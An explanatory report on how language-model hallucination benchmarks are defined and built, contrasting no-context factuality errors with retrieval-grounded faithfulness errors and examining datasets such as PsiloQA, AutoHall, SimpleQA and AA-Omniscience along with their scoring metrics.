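# Hallucinations Elicited Without Context: Their Use in Factuality Benchmarks and How They Differ from Retrieval-Grounded Hallucinations

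## What counts as a hallucination with and without a source text

A hallucination is a statement that a language model presents as information but that is false or unsupported by the text the model should have worked from. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write by predicting piece by piece how a text is likely to continue, and their wrong answers are as fluent as their right ones. Researchers therefore build benchmarks, or standard tests of how models go wrong, and detectors, programs that flag the wrong parts of an answer. Many benchmarks use errors that models made when answering factual questions with nothing to read, while many products give the model search results or company documents before it answers. It therefore matters whether the two situations produce the same kind of error.

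The term "hallucination" came from machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, 2025). Summarization researchers then adopted it. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) counts any part of a summary that the document does not support as a hallucination, even if it is true. As models became better at answering without a document, people began to use the same term for false statements.

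Liu and colleagues illustrate the clash with Sherlock Holmes. A model receives a passage saying that Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where he lives, it replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. Someone who works on summarization might mark this as a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who works on general question answering might not, because it is true.

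### Answering from memory and answering from passages

In an invented example, a user asks what year the Kestrel Bridge opened, and the correct answer is 1931. If the prompt contains only the question, the model has no source text to consult or cite. It has to rely on its parametric knowledge, which is whatever information training stored in its parameters, the numbers that make up the model. This is called no-context prompting, though some papers use "zero-context" or "closed-book" instead.

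In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component finds passages relevant to the question, and the software adds them to the prompt before the model answers. Often the prompt also tells the model to use only those passages. For *RAGTruth* (2024), a collection of labelled errors from RAG, Niu, Wu and colleagues told models to answer questions strictly from three passages, and to say that they were unable to answer if the passages lacked the information. Even with such an instruction, the model still has its parametric knowledge and can use it in the answer.

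Supplied text also varies in quality. *RefChecker* (Hu, Ru and colleagues, 2024) separates zero context from "noisy context", where a search returns passages that may be irrelevant, and from "accurate context", where the prompt contains a clean text, such as a report to summarize.

When the prompt contains no source text, an answer can be checked only against facts about the world, but when it includes passages, the answer can also be checked against them. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) defines faithfulness as consistency with the provided source and uses factuality to mean agreement with world knowledge. A factuality error is therefore a false statement about the world, while a faithfulness error is a statement that the supplied text contradicts or does not support, whether or not it is true.

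### One question, four outcomes

The two standards can come apart in both directions. Here is the bridge again, with different passages in the prompt.

| Outcome | What the passage says | Model's answer | Factuality error? | Faithfulness error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and supported | It opened in 1931 | 1931 | No | No |
| True but unsupported | Its length and cost, no date | 1931 | No | Yes |
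| False but supported | It opened in 1913 (a misprint) | 1913 | Yes | No |
| False and unsupported | It opened in 1931 | 1947 | Yes | Yes |

A factuality benchmark counts the last two rows as errors, while a faithfulness benchmark counts the second and the last. A faithfulness benchmark can mark a true answer wrong because it contradicts the passage. This happens if the passage contains the misprint and the model answers 1931. In a similar example from *FaithBench* (2024), a summarization benchmark, the passage says that water has a smell, so the sentence "water is odorless" counts as a hallucination.

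In their RAG dataset, Niu and colleagues deliberately count details missing from the passages as hallucinations, even where they may be true, because a model's stored knowledge can be out of date and models often get fine details wrong. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to its own RAG dataset, TRIVIA+. In one of its training examples for annotators, an article mentions "Docter" in connection with *Toy Story 5*, and an answer describes him as Pete Docter, Chief Creative Officer of Pixar. The correct label is "Not Mentioned", which makes the answer unfaithful, because the article never says who holds that post. Annotators label an answer "Supported" if the article supports it, even if the answer is plainly wrong.

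*Evaluating LLMs’ Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization* (Qi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) studies news summaries and assumes the articles are correct. This rules out the false-but-supported case, in which a summary is faithful to its article but false. The assumption is reasonable for a news archive but much less so for web search, where incorrect pages are one of the main problems.

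In *RAGTruth*, Niu and colleagues gave unsupported but true statements their own tag. It covers 13.5% of the 14,289 stretches of text labelled as hallucinations, but between 25% and 37% in the question-answering part, depending on the model. Maynez and colleagues, by contrast, found that over 90% of the additions with no basis in the document were erroneous. The models plausibly explain at least part of the difference. The summarizers of 2020 had much less world knowledge, and the ones with general pretraining already made the largest share of true additions. The *RAGTruth* tag is also looser than a fact-check, since it marks what "may be truthful". Still, a detector trained on *RAGTruth* learns to flag some statements that a factuality benchmark would accept.

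### A reference that the model never saw

No-context benchmarks judge answers only by whether they are true of the world. Checking thousands of answers this way is slow, so builders usually compare them with a reference that the answering model never saw, either a short correct answer or a passage that contains it. For PsiloQA, the dataset that Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues present in *When Models Lie, We Learn* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o compares each answer with both. Such comparisons can turn a factuality test into a test of faithfulness to a text that was never in the prompt.

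*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) writes out the two rules, using R for the reference and c for any single claim in the answer.

- **Reference faithfulness:** the answer is a hallucination if, for at least one c, R ⊭ c. In words, the reference does not give enough evidence for the claim.
- **Factual correctness:** the answer is a hallucination if, for at least one c, either R ⊨ ¬c (the reference contradicts the claim) or c is a specific, checkable claim and is untrue.

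The rules give different results when a model adds a true detail to a correct answer, but not when it gives a correct answer alone, gives a wrong answer, or adds a false detail to a correct answer. If the reference reads "1931" and the model writes "1931, as a railway bridge", the first rule counts this as a hallucination even if it was a railway bridge.

Valjakka and colleagues tested how much this matters by having three small open models answer 300 questions. A human annotator labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness, and a second annotator independently labelled 300 of them. Their agreement was strong, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The researchers then asked language models to do the same labelling. With a prompt in the style of the first rule, GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of the 147 Mistral-7B answers that the annotator had judged correct, and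 its kappa with the human labels was 0.02. With a prompt that spelled out the second rule, it flagged only 40 of those answers, and kappa rose to 0.62. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 28 with the first prompt and 24 with the second, so a more capable judge does not necessarily need the second rule spelled out, though capability does not guarantee that a judge will apply that rule without being told.

A follow-up test supports the explanation. Cutting the extra details out of answers reduced the false alarm rate under the first prompt from 52.9% to 23.2%. PsiloQA's judge receives a passage as well as a short answer, which should leave fewer true details unsupported, but the problem remains because no passage contains everything that is true about its subject.

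### "Intrinsic" and "extrinsic"

Many papers sort hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic, older terms that have become hard to use. Maynez and colleagues called an error intrinsic if it distorted material from the document, and extrinsic if it added something readers could not infer from the document. Chen and colleagues define the terms similarly, calling errors intrinsic if they are inconsistent with the supplied context and extrinsic if they cannot be verified from it.

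*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta, defines an intrinsic hallucination as output inconsistent with the input, and an extrinsic one as output inconsistent with the model's training data. Training data thus becomes a third standard, alongside the world and the supplied text. Suppose a model whose training data ends in September 2023 says at the end of 2024 that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. This is false, because Paris hosted the Games that summer, but it agrees with the training data, so *HalluLens* counts it as a failure of factuality and not as a hallucination.

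This distinction has some merit, since a model that was never trained on text about the Paris Games needs a different remedy from one that invents a bookshop. It is hard to apply, though, because outsiders can rarely inspect the training data. Bang and colleagues therefore draw their questions from Wikipedia, which they assume most advanced models have trained on.

Chen and colleagues and *HalluLens* define the terms in ways that can classify the same statement differently. Suppose the passage about the bridge gives no date and the model supplies 1931, which it learned correctly in training. The statement is extrinsic under Chen and colleagues' definitions because it cannot be verified from the passage. It is intrinsic under the *HalluLens* definitions because the input does not support it and it does not conflict with the training data.

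The same thing happens to whole datasets. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) classifies *RAGTruth* as an intrinsic benchmark, yet most of the errors in it are baseless additions, which Chen and colleagues would call extrinsic. The paper warns that comparing results across benchmarks "partly compares definitions rather than methods". *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models* (2026) uses yet another definition, in which intrinsic errors are mistakes of interpretation or reasoning. To reduce the risk of confusion, the rest of this report uses "factuality error" and "faithfulness error" instead, except when discussing a work's own categories.

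### Where the errors come from

Two datasets can apply the same standard and still contain very different errors, because their builders got hold of them differently.

An induced hallucination is an error that researchers produce deliberately. For HaluEval, a dataset from 2023, researchers prompted a model to write incorrect answers. Qi and colleagues used a program that attached descriptions to names in correct summaries, so that Belfast became "a city of the United Kingdom" in one version and "a city in America" in another. Inducing errors takes little work, and the researchers know where each error is, but such errors may be easier to detect than natural ones. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a detector on each of several datasets and measured its F1, a score that accounts for both missed errors and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The detector scored 0.996 on HaluEval, against 0.67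 on *RAGTruth* and 0.66 on TRIVIA+. HaluEval also has shorter passages and a higher share of wrong answers, which may explain part of the gap.

A natural hallucination, which Chen and colleagues call "organic", is an error that a model makes while trying to answer correctly. Errors from no-context prompting usually count as natural because the model isn't told to make a mistake, even though withholding the document makes one more likely.

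Natural errors also differ in whether anyone wanted the answer. Some are wrong answers to questions that users asked a chatbot because they needed to know something. In PsiloQA, nobody needed the answers, because GPT-4o wrote the questions from Wikipedia passages. *RAGTruth* falls between these cases. Its question-answering part uses questions that people typed into a search engine, but researchers chose the ones about daily life and put them to the models themselves.

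Published lists sometimes classify the same dataset differently. Rykov and colleagues list FAVA-Bench as synthetic, while Chen and colleagues list it as organic. They probably disagree because the benchmark's makers also produced training data by having models insert errors.

### Labelled answers and question sets

The word "benchmark" can refer to a detection dataset or a question set. A detection dataset is used to test detectors on a fixed set of labeled answers, with either one label for the whole answer or span-level labels that mark the exact words at fault. In a question set, each new model generates its own answers to questions that come with reference answers. The model's score shows how often it is right, wrong or abstains, meaning that it declines to answer or says it does not know. *HalluLens* has tasks of this second kind. Question sets can also be used to build detection datasets,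 as when Valjakka and colleagues took questions from existing sets, saved three models' answers and had people label them.

The share of wrong answers in a detection dataset is little guide to how often models err, because builders may look for errors. Chen and colleagues, for example, kept questions on which one model's answer barely overlapped with the correct one. A hallucination rate from a question set does describe a model, but it depends on the denominator. In their short-answer task, Bang and colleagues divide the number of wrong answers by the number of attempted answers, which excludes abstentions.

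One reason to treat the errors a model makes without a source text as real is that nobody told the model to make them. However, a judge that marks true details as wrong will count some correct statements as errors. The errors may also not be typical of ordinary use, because answering questions drawn from Wikipedia without access to search is an unusual situation for a model.

It is unclear whether hallucinations elicited without context can stand in for retrieval-grounded ones, for instance as training data for a detector that will work on a RAG product. Hu and colleagues found that, on average, 25% of models' claims contradicted the supplied or reference text when the models had no context, compared with 13% with retrieved passages and 6% with clean text. They used different questions in each setting, which may explain part of the fall. The lower error rates also don't show whether the remaining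 errors are of the same kind.

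## How a dataset of no-context errors is built

Mu-SHROOM, a 2025 contest in SemEval, a regular series of language technology competitions, invited research teams to build detectors that mark the wrong words in language models' answers. 43 teams took part. The organisers collected answers from 38 models in 14 languages and had people label them by hand. Because this is slow work, the labelled part is small. Rykov and colleagues list 499 answers for development and 1,902 for the final test. The organisers also released 3,351 unlabelled answers for training, in only four of the languages.

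*SmurfCat at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Rykov, Olisov and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest entry that combined a model trained on the team's own synthesised dataset, PsiloQA, with measures of how uncertain the answering model was. Rykov and colleagues published their paper on the dataset that November. PsiloQA has 70,044 answers, about 29 times as many as the labelled part of Mu-SHROOM, and GPT-4o, rather than people, labelled them. Because the dataset was made for the contest, it covers the same 14 languages and its answering models come from the contest's list.

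### One question from start to finish

The pipeline begins with a random Wikipedia page. On a poster about the dataset, Rykov and colleagues use the page on Japan Airlines, which gives 1987 as the year the airline became fully private.

GPT-4o reads the passage and writes three question-answer pairs, one easy, one medium and one hard. The researchers require each question to ask for a single fact from the passage, in the passage's language, without mentioning the passage or asking for an opinion. In a third of cases, they also request a long, detailed reference answer. For Japan Airlines, GPT-4o wrote "In what year was Japan Airlines fully privatised?" and gave 1987 as the reference answer.

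Another model then receives the question alone. In the poster's example, it answered "JAL was fully privatised in 1989". Nobody told the model to get the year wrong, so this is a natural hallucination.

GPT-4o is used again to label the errors. It receives the passage, the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and copies out the model's answer with tags around whatever is wrong. In this example, it tagged only "1989". Its instructions are to tag precise spans, usually one to several words long, and to avoid tagging the whole answer.

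The instructions define an error as something on the topic of the question that "contradicts the relevant passage or introduces new information". The second half is the reference-faithfulness rule from the previous section, so GPT-4o can tag even a true detail that the passage doesn't mention. But GPT-4o should leave an answer untagged if it misses the point of the question without contradicting the passage, so some of the "clean" answers may be irrelevant rather than correct.

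The last step is filtering. Simple rules remove samples with unclosed or empty tags and samples where GPT-4o changed the wording while copying. Then gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, removes questions that make no sense without the passage, such as one about the new name of "the museum" after its relocation. It also removes questions that call for a judgement, such as a request to discuss the significance of someone's contributions, and refusals, such as "I couldn't find any information about Li Chengjiang." Answers that express doubt but still offer some information stay in.

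The Japan Airlines question passes all these checks because it names its subject, it has a factual answer, and the model attempted it. Filtering removed 6,575 samples in total, or about one in twelve.

### What the finished dataset contains

PsiloQA has 63,792 samples for training, 3,355 for validation and 2,897 for testing. Nearly 23,000 samples are in English, while German has the fewest, with about 1,500. Around 14,000 answers contain no marked error, around 50,000 contain one marked span, and the rest contain two to ten. Most spans are shorter than five words.

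The samples below, from Rykov and colleagues, show what these errors look like. The last two questions are translated from French and German.

| Question | Reference answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| When was Lillian Richter born? | 1915 | 1932 |
| What is the title of Troy Cassar-Daley's eleventh studio album? | *Things I Carry Around* | "The Greatest Hits" |
| What is the name of the stadium in Blackpool? | Bloomfield Road | Blackpool Stadium |
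| What is the Latin name of the *Rotstieliger Zwerg-Täubling* (a mushroom)? | *Russula font-queri* | "Amanita rubescens-Team" |

In most of these examples, the model gave an answer of the right type, such as a year for a year or a title for a title. "Blackpool Stadium" is a guess a person might make. The mushroom answer is stranger because *Amanita rubescens* is a real species from a different family, and the word "Team" doesn't belong in the answer.

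All 24 answering models are open-weight, so anyone can download them. They range from a version of SmolLM2 with 135 million parameters to models with about 9 billion. Rykov and colleagues list eight models for English but only one each for ten of the other languages. This makes it hard to compare languages using PsiloQA, because a difference between Catalan and Swedish answers could just as easily come from the two models that wrote them as from the languages.

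### What "17 times cheaper" compares

Rykov and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o's labelling cost $535, based on the price of its input and output text. They compare this with the question-answering part of *RAGTruth*, which paid annotators $25 an hour and had two people label each answer. They estimate that the human labelling cost roughly $3,000 and conclude that PsiloQA was over 17 times cheaper to produce.

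However, $3,000 is only 5.6 times $535. The figure of 17 most likely refers to the English part of PsiloQA alone. Rykov and colleagues give it when comparing detectors trained on English PsiloQA with those trained on *RAGTruth*, and English makes up about a third of the samples. That share of the cost is about $176, and $3,000 is 17 times as much. The saving per labelled answer is much larger.

| What is compared | PsiloQA | *RAGTruth* question answering | Ratio |
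|---|---|---|---|
| Whole dataset | $535 | about $3,000 | 5.6 |
| English samples only | about $176 | about $3,000 | 17 |
| One labelled answer | about 0.8 cents | about 51 cents | 66 |

The $3,000 figure is probably too low. At $25 an hour, it pays for 120 hours of work. The question-answering part of *RAGTruth* has 5,934 answers, each with two annotators, so each annotator would have about 36 seconds per answer to read it and three passages and mark the errors. The $535 covers GPT-4o's labelling but not the computing needed to run the 24 answering models and the filter. Machine labelling is still far cheaper per answer, but how many times cheaper depends on which costs are counted.

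### Measuring agreement between two sets of marks

To check GPT-4o's labels, Rykov and colleagues compared the words it marked with the words people marked. This is harder than comparing yes-or-no verdicts, because two people can agree that an answer is wrong and still mark different words. The researchers used two measures for the comparison, which they also use to score detectors.

**Intersection over union (IoU)** treats each set of marks as a set of characters. If L is the set of characters that the labels mark as wrong, and D is the set that a detector marks, then

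IoU = |D ∩ L| / |D ∪ L|

IoU is the number of characters that both mark, divided by the number that at least one of them marks. In "JAL was fully privatised in 1989", L consists of the four digits. If a detector marks "in 1989", which is seven characters with the space, the overlap is 4 and the union is 7, so IoU is 0.57. A detector that marks all 32 characters of the answer scores 4/32, or about 0.13.

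IoU therefore penalizes small boundary differences heavily. The first detector found the error but lost almost half of its score over one short word and a space. IoU is also undefined when an answer has no errors and the detector correctly marks nothing, because both sets are empty and the formula gives 0/0. Scorers have to assign a score to that case by convention.

**Average precision (AP)** works on a detector's scores before anyone decides where to draw the line. Many detectors give each piece of text a number for how suspicious it looks, and a threshold then turns the numbers into marks. To compute AP, one sorts the characters from most to least suspicious and goes down the list:

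AP = Σ p(n) × Δr(n)

Here p(n) is the precision after n characters, the share of those n that are actually wrong. Recall is the share of all wrong characters that have been found so far, and Δr(n) is how much recall rises with the nth character.

Suppose the detector's five most suspicious characters are 1, 9, n, 8 and 9, in that order, where the "n" comes from "in". Each digit raises recall by a quarter, and the "n" doesn't raise it. Precision at the four digits is 1/1, 2/2, 3/4 and 4/5, so AP is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.8) / 4, or about 0.89. If the detector had ranked all four digits at the top, AP would have been 1 regardless of the threshold. A detector that ranks the characters well but sets the threshold in the wrong place can therefore have a high AP and a low IoU.

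### How far to trust the labels

For the check, three annotators with master's degrees marked the errors in 100 random answers from the English test set. They followed the same general instructions as GPT-4o.

| Comparison | AP | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators with one another (average over pairs) | 80.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-4o with the annotators' combined marks | 84.3% | 71.0% |

GPT-4o agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with one another. The two rows aren't strictly comparable, because the second depends on how the three annotators' marks are combined. For IoU, Rykov and colleagues counted a character as wrong if any of the three had marked it, so one annotator who marks a lot of text can enlarge the target and lower GPT-4o's score. For AP, they averaged the three sets of marks, which smooths out differences between annotators and may have helped GPT-4o. The sample is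 also small, with a reported worst-case margin of error of about 9.8%.

The other 13 languages had no such check, even though Rykov and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o is better in some languages than in others. Their indirect evidence is that detectors trained on PsiloQA also do well on Mu-SHROOM, where people made the labels. This is somewhat reassuring, because a detector trained on random marks would fail there, but the test is not very demanding, since the answers in the two datasets come from many of the same models.

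A more basic limitation is that the annotators followed the same instructions as GPT-4o. Their agreement shows that GPT-4o applies the rule much as people would, but not that the marked words are false. If the rule treats a true extra detail as an error, people and GPT-4o may agree in marking it. Valjakka and colleagues found false alarms of this kind, though they are probably rarer in PsiloQA, where many answers are too short to include extra details.

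Agreement about the marks is also weak evidence that the question was a good one. In one of the printed samples, the question is which company the film director Albert Herman mainly worked for, and the reference answer is Producers Releasing Corporation. But the passage says that Herman worked "mainly on low-budget movies for companies such as Producers Releasing Corporation", which makes the company one example among several and not necessarily his main employer. The answering model wrote "Albert Herman & Cie.", which looks like an invention. But a model that correctly named another studio as Herman's main employer would probably have been marked wrong too.

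GPT-4o both writes the questions and labels the answers. If it misreads a passage when writing a question, it may well misread it the same way when labelling the answer, and the filters don't check for that kind of mistake. Rykov and colleagues suggest using several strong models as labellers and averaging their spans. This would help with the labels, but less with the questions, unless other models also checked the reference answers.

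Human labels have problems too, since Mu-SHROOM's annotators often disagreed about which words to mark. The three annotators in the PsiloQA check had identical instructions, but on average two of them agreed on only about three quarters of the characters that either had marked. A detector that reached an IoU of 0.95 on PsiloQA would therefore mostly have learned where GPT-4o tends to begin and end a span.

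### Which errors the design favours

Most Wikipedia articles are about people, places and things that few readers have heard of, so a random page is usually obscure. A small model may have seen very little in training about Lillian Richter, an American lithographer, for example. GPT-4o still rated the question about her year of birth as easy, and it is easy for someone who can read the passage. The difficulty levels describe how hard a question looks alongside its passage, but the obscurity of the subject probably matters much more for a model answering from memory.

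PsiloQA mostly contains one kind of error, in which a model doesn't know a fact and supplies a plausible name, date or place. An automatic classifier put roughly 25–30% of the samples under geography and about as many under sports. The instructions rule out questions that need reasoning or imagination, so there will be few errors of logic. The models had no source to read, so none of the errors can come from misreading one. Rykov and colleagues warn that collecting errors in this way may underrepresent some types, and that real applications often involve noisier or more specialised text.

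The errors in the dataset also depend on which models answered the questions. Several of them, including Falcon-7B and Zephyr-7B, date from 2023, and even the largest is much smaller than the models behind the main chatbots of 2026. Those newer models can recall far more facts and would presumably answer many of PsiloQA's questions correctly. They still make errors, but on other questions, and their errors may look different. "Amanita rubescens-Team" is the kind of error one expects from a weak model, and a detector could learn to catch such errors without getting better at spotting a wrong date in a fluent paragraph.

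In principle this is easy to fix, because anyone can rerun the pipeline with newer models. The public code, s-nlp's *PsiloQA*, lets users add models, choose languages and run every stage with a single command. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) describes a new collection made by putting PsiloQA's questions to SmolLM2 without retrieval. Researchers compared its answers with the reference answers and marked any text that contradicted them or contained invented entities. They stored the marks as character positions because different models split the same text into different tokens, the units they read and write. But SmolLM2 is one of the small models PsiloQA already used, so the new data adds more errors from the same family of models and doesn't bring the collection up to date.

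### An earlier automated route

Like the later PsiloQA, *AutoHall* (Cao, Yang and Zhao, 2023) was designed to be rebuilt for each new model, because labelled errors go out of date whenever a developer upgrades a model. It collects new errors without human labelling, starting from claims that fact-checkers have already judged true or false, on subjects such as climate and health.

A model receives a claim and a note that nobody knows whether it is true, and has to provide a reference about the claim, summarised in a paragraph. The same model then reads the claim together with that paragraph and decides whether the claim is true. If its verdict differs from the fact-checkers', the paragraph counts as a hallucination.

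One of the claims was that the motorcycle racer Nicky Hayden died on 19 May 2017; he actually died on 22 May. ChatGPT produced a summary of a supposed *Guardian* report, dated 22 May, saying that Hayden had died on the 19th. The summary went into the dataset because it would lead a reader to judge the claim true, although fact-checkers had judged it false.

This is an ingenious way to get labels with very little effort, but the labels are rough. The comparison tests only the verdict, so if a model invents a newspaper article to support a true claim, the verdict is correct and the invented article is labelled reliable. The classification step also makes mistakes. When Cao and colleagues checked 100 of ChatGPT's verdicts on climate claims by hand, 92 were correct. The method flagged about 20% of references in that setting as hallucinations, so in the worst case about two fifths of the flagged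 references could be misclassified.

AutoHall's errors also differ from PsiloQA's. AutoHall gives the model no document, but it does give it a claim that may be false, and the Hayden summary repeats the false date from its claim. Cao and colleagues note that incorrect information in the prompt can cause models to make errors. PsiloQA's questions usually contain no false information for the model to repeat, so its errors are a purer sample of what models produce from memory.

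### Why the share of errors is not an error rate

About four in five answers in PsiloQA contain a marked error. In AutoHall the share was initially between 18% and 28%, depending on the model, the claims and the randomness setting. Cao and colleagues then brought it to 50% by adding an equal number of reliable references to each set of hallucinations. *Analyzing the Correlation Between Hallucinations and Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the number of hallucinations in three other detection datasets: all 2,401 labelled answers in Mu-SHROOM, half of the 20,000 in HaluEval, and 7,170 of the 14,900 in HaluBench, a set of English questions from fields such as finance and medicine.

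These shares vary so much because the builders chose different questions and kept different answers. If Rykov and colleagues had picked the thousand most-read Wikipedia articles instead of random ones, the same 24 models would very likely have made fewer errors. There would probably have been more errors if they had used only the smallest models. The number of marked spans per answer is also a poor measure of a model's quality. Zephyr-7B averages 2.41 and the smallest SmolLM2 averages 2.09, although Zephyr has about fifty times as many parameters. This is most likely because Zephyr writes longer answers, which leave more room for errors.

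Removing refusals further distorts the models' error rates. For example, Model A might decline eight of ten questions and get the other two wrong, while Model B answers all ten and gets five wrong. With refusals removed, Model A has an error rate of 100% and Model B has one of 50%, even though Model B gave more than twice as many false answers.

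## Question sets that score models without context

Question sets count refusals, which PsiloQA's builders filtered out, separately from wrong answers. The resulting scores depend heavily on how the questions were chosen and on the denominator, so they are not a direct measure of how often models make things up.

### SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified

OpenAI released SimpleQA in 2024. Wei, Karina and colleagues describe it in *Measuring Short-Form Factuality in Large Language Models*. SimpleQA has 4,326 questions, each with a single short answer that shouldn't change over time. For each one, a person wrote the question and answer, and a second person answered the question independently. The question stayed in the set only if the two answers agreed.

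The questions also had to be hard for the models of the day. Writers saw answers from four OpenAI models and had to write a different question if all four were correct. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, got 38% of the final set right without web search. The score is low partly because this rule excluded questions that all four models answered correctly.

Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the questions had faulty reference answers or similar problems. These questions hardly affect the results of a model that gets 38% right, but they could account for almost a third of the apparent errors of a model that gets 90% right. In *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google therefore cut the set to 1,000 questions. They removed near-duplicates, evened out the mix of subjects and resolved cases where sources disagreed about the answer. They also revised the grading model's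 instructions.

### How AA-Omniscience gets its questions

SimpleQA needed a lot of human labour, which makes it slow to extend or update. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, used a more automated method in November 2025. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating et al., 2025) describes a set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and a combined domain for science, engineering and mathematics. The researchers chose these domains over trivia because people who work in them increasingly use language models and need precise facts. The six domains account for 44% of US wages.

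An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 writes the questions. It starts from an authoritative source, such as a software project's documentation, and asks for a short, exact answer, like a name, date or number. It then filters the questions for similarity, difficulty and ambiguity, and rewrites some of them.

Many of the rewrites fix questions that make sense only with the source open. For example, "What error is thrown in the example of super.prop?" refers to an example on a particular page about JavaScript. The agent changed it to ask which type of error JavaScript throws when a programmer uses the delete operator on super.prop. Another question asked which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law, and the agent narrowed it by specifying a Privy Council case from 2020. Some questions could not be fixed, including one about the exact date on which the Python 3.13 documentation was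 last modified, which even an expert Python programmer could fail to know.

The difficulty filter instead depends on how models perform. Jackson and colleagues want questions that only an expert in the field could answer. They test each question on models from many laboratories and use the results to make sure the final set is hard enough.

GPT-5 writes, filters and revises the questions, so their wording may suit other models in the GPT-5 family, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge. The questions are also all in English, and many of the sources come from English-speaking countries.

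### Permission to abstain

The model under test receives the topic, the question and a short instruction to reply with just the answer. If it doesn't know, or needs more context or tools, it is told to say so, because that is better than getting the answer wrong.

A second model then grades the reply. Jackson and colleagues chose a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash because its grades matched human grades better than those of three other models, including GPT-5. The grader gives each reply one of four grades. The paper illustrates them with a question about the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, for which the reference answer is 24.8.

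| Grade | Symbol for the count | Example reply |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | c | 24.8 |
| Partially correct | p | 25 |
| Incorrect | i | 28.0 |
| Not attempted | a | A statement that the model isn't certain of the value |

The grader is strict about precision but lenient about hedged guesses. If a feature first appeared in version 1.5.0 of NumPy, a Python library, the grader marks "1.5" as incorrect. But if a model answers that it doesn't know who came up with the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy, and adds that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet, the grader marks the question as not attempted, even though Ginet is correct and Goldman is not. A model can therefore avoid the penalty for a wrong guess by first answering that it doesn't know.

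The grading instructions are somewhat inconsistent. They accept "100.2 million" as correct when the reference is "100 million", but count "28.1 million" as only partially correct when the reference is 28. They also accept a height of 1.75 metres for someone who is 1.73 metres tall, despite a rule that numbers must match to the last significant figure. These inconsistencies probably affect few answers.

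### The index and the hallucination rate

Jackson and colleagues combine the four counts into the Omniscience Index, which runs from −100 to 100:

Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

A right answer gains a point, a wrong one loses a point, and abstentions and partial answers count as zero. They also report accuracy, which is the share of all questions that the model gets right, and a hallucination rate:

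Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The denominator here excludes correct answers, so the rate measures how often a model that fails to answer correctly gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining or giving a partial one.

At launch, GPT-5 with its reasoning effort set to high had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. The two figures add up to more than 100% because they are shares of different totals. GPT-5 failed to get 61% of the questions right, and it gave wrong answers to 81% of those:

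Wrong answers = 0.81 × 61% ≈ 49% of all questions

Omniscience Index ≈ 39 − 49 = −10

The other 12% of replies were abstentions or partial answers. The same arithmetic gives the unpublished figures for three other models from the launch, which are marked "about".

| Model | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | about 49% | about 31% | 4.8 |
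| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | about 39% | about 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | about 22% | about −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | about 49% | about −10 |

Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index of the 36 models, and only three scored above zero. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored higher than GPT-5 even though it answered less than half as many questions correctly, because it gave wrong answers much less often.

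If a model has a probability q of being right, answering adds an average of q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 points to its index. This is positive only when q is above 0.5, so a model maximises its expected index by answering whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. In tests that score only accuracy, a guess can never lower the score, which may be one reason why models learn to guess. But the index's prompt doesn't give the 0.5 threshold. It states only that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong, and a model that is 70% sure might reasonably abstain.

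A model that abstained on every question would score 0, which would have put it in fourth place at launch. Jackson and colleagues point out this weakness and note that no real model abstained on more than 58% of the questions. They suggest that a future version could deduct only half a point for a wrong answer, which would lower the break-even probability to one third.

### Results in late 2026

Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 1.1 on October 27. It removed questions it had already made public and "saturated" questions, which are no longer hard enough to be useful. It also added new questions and revised ambiguous or erroneous ones. The new set has 3,000 private questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, which models still answer without tools. The index is now called the Net Score.

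The next day, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place. The table combines its results in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) with those on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard at the start of November. Again, "about" marks a derived figure.

| Model | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions | Net Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | about 5% | 54 |
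| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | 50% | about 17% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | about 69% | about 22% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | about 2% | 46 |

Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon have the same Net Score, but Fable gets 20 percentage points more of the questions right and about 20 points more of them wrong. Argon abstains or gives a partial answer about half the time. Someone who can easily check an answer might well prefer Fable, but Argon would be better for someone who can't.

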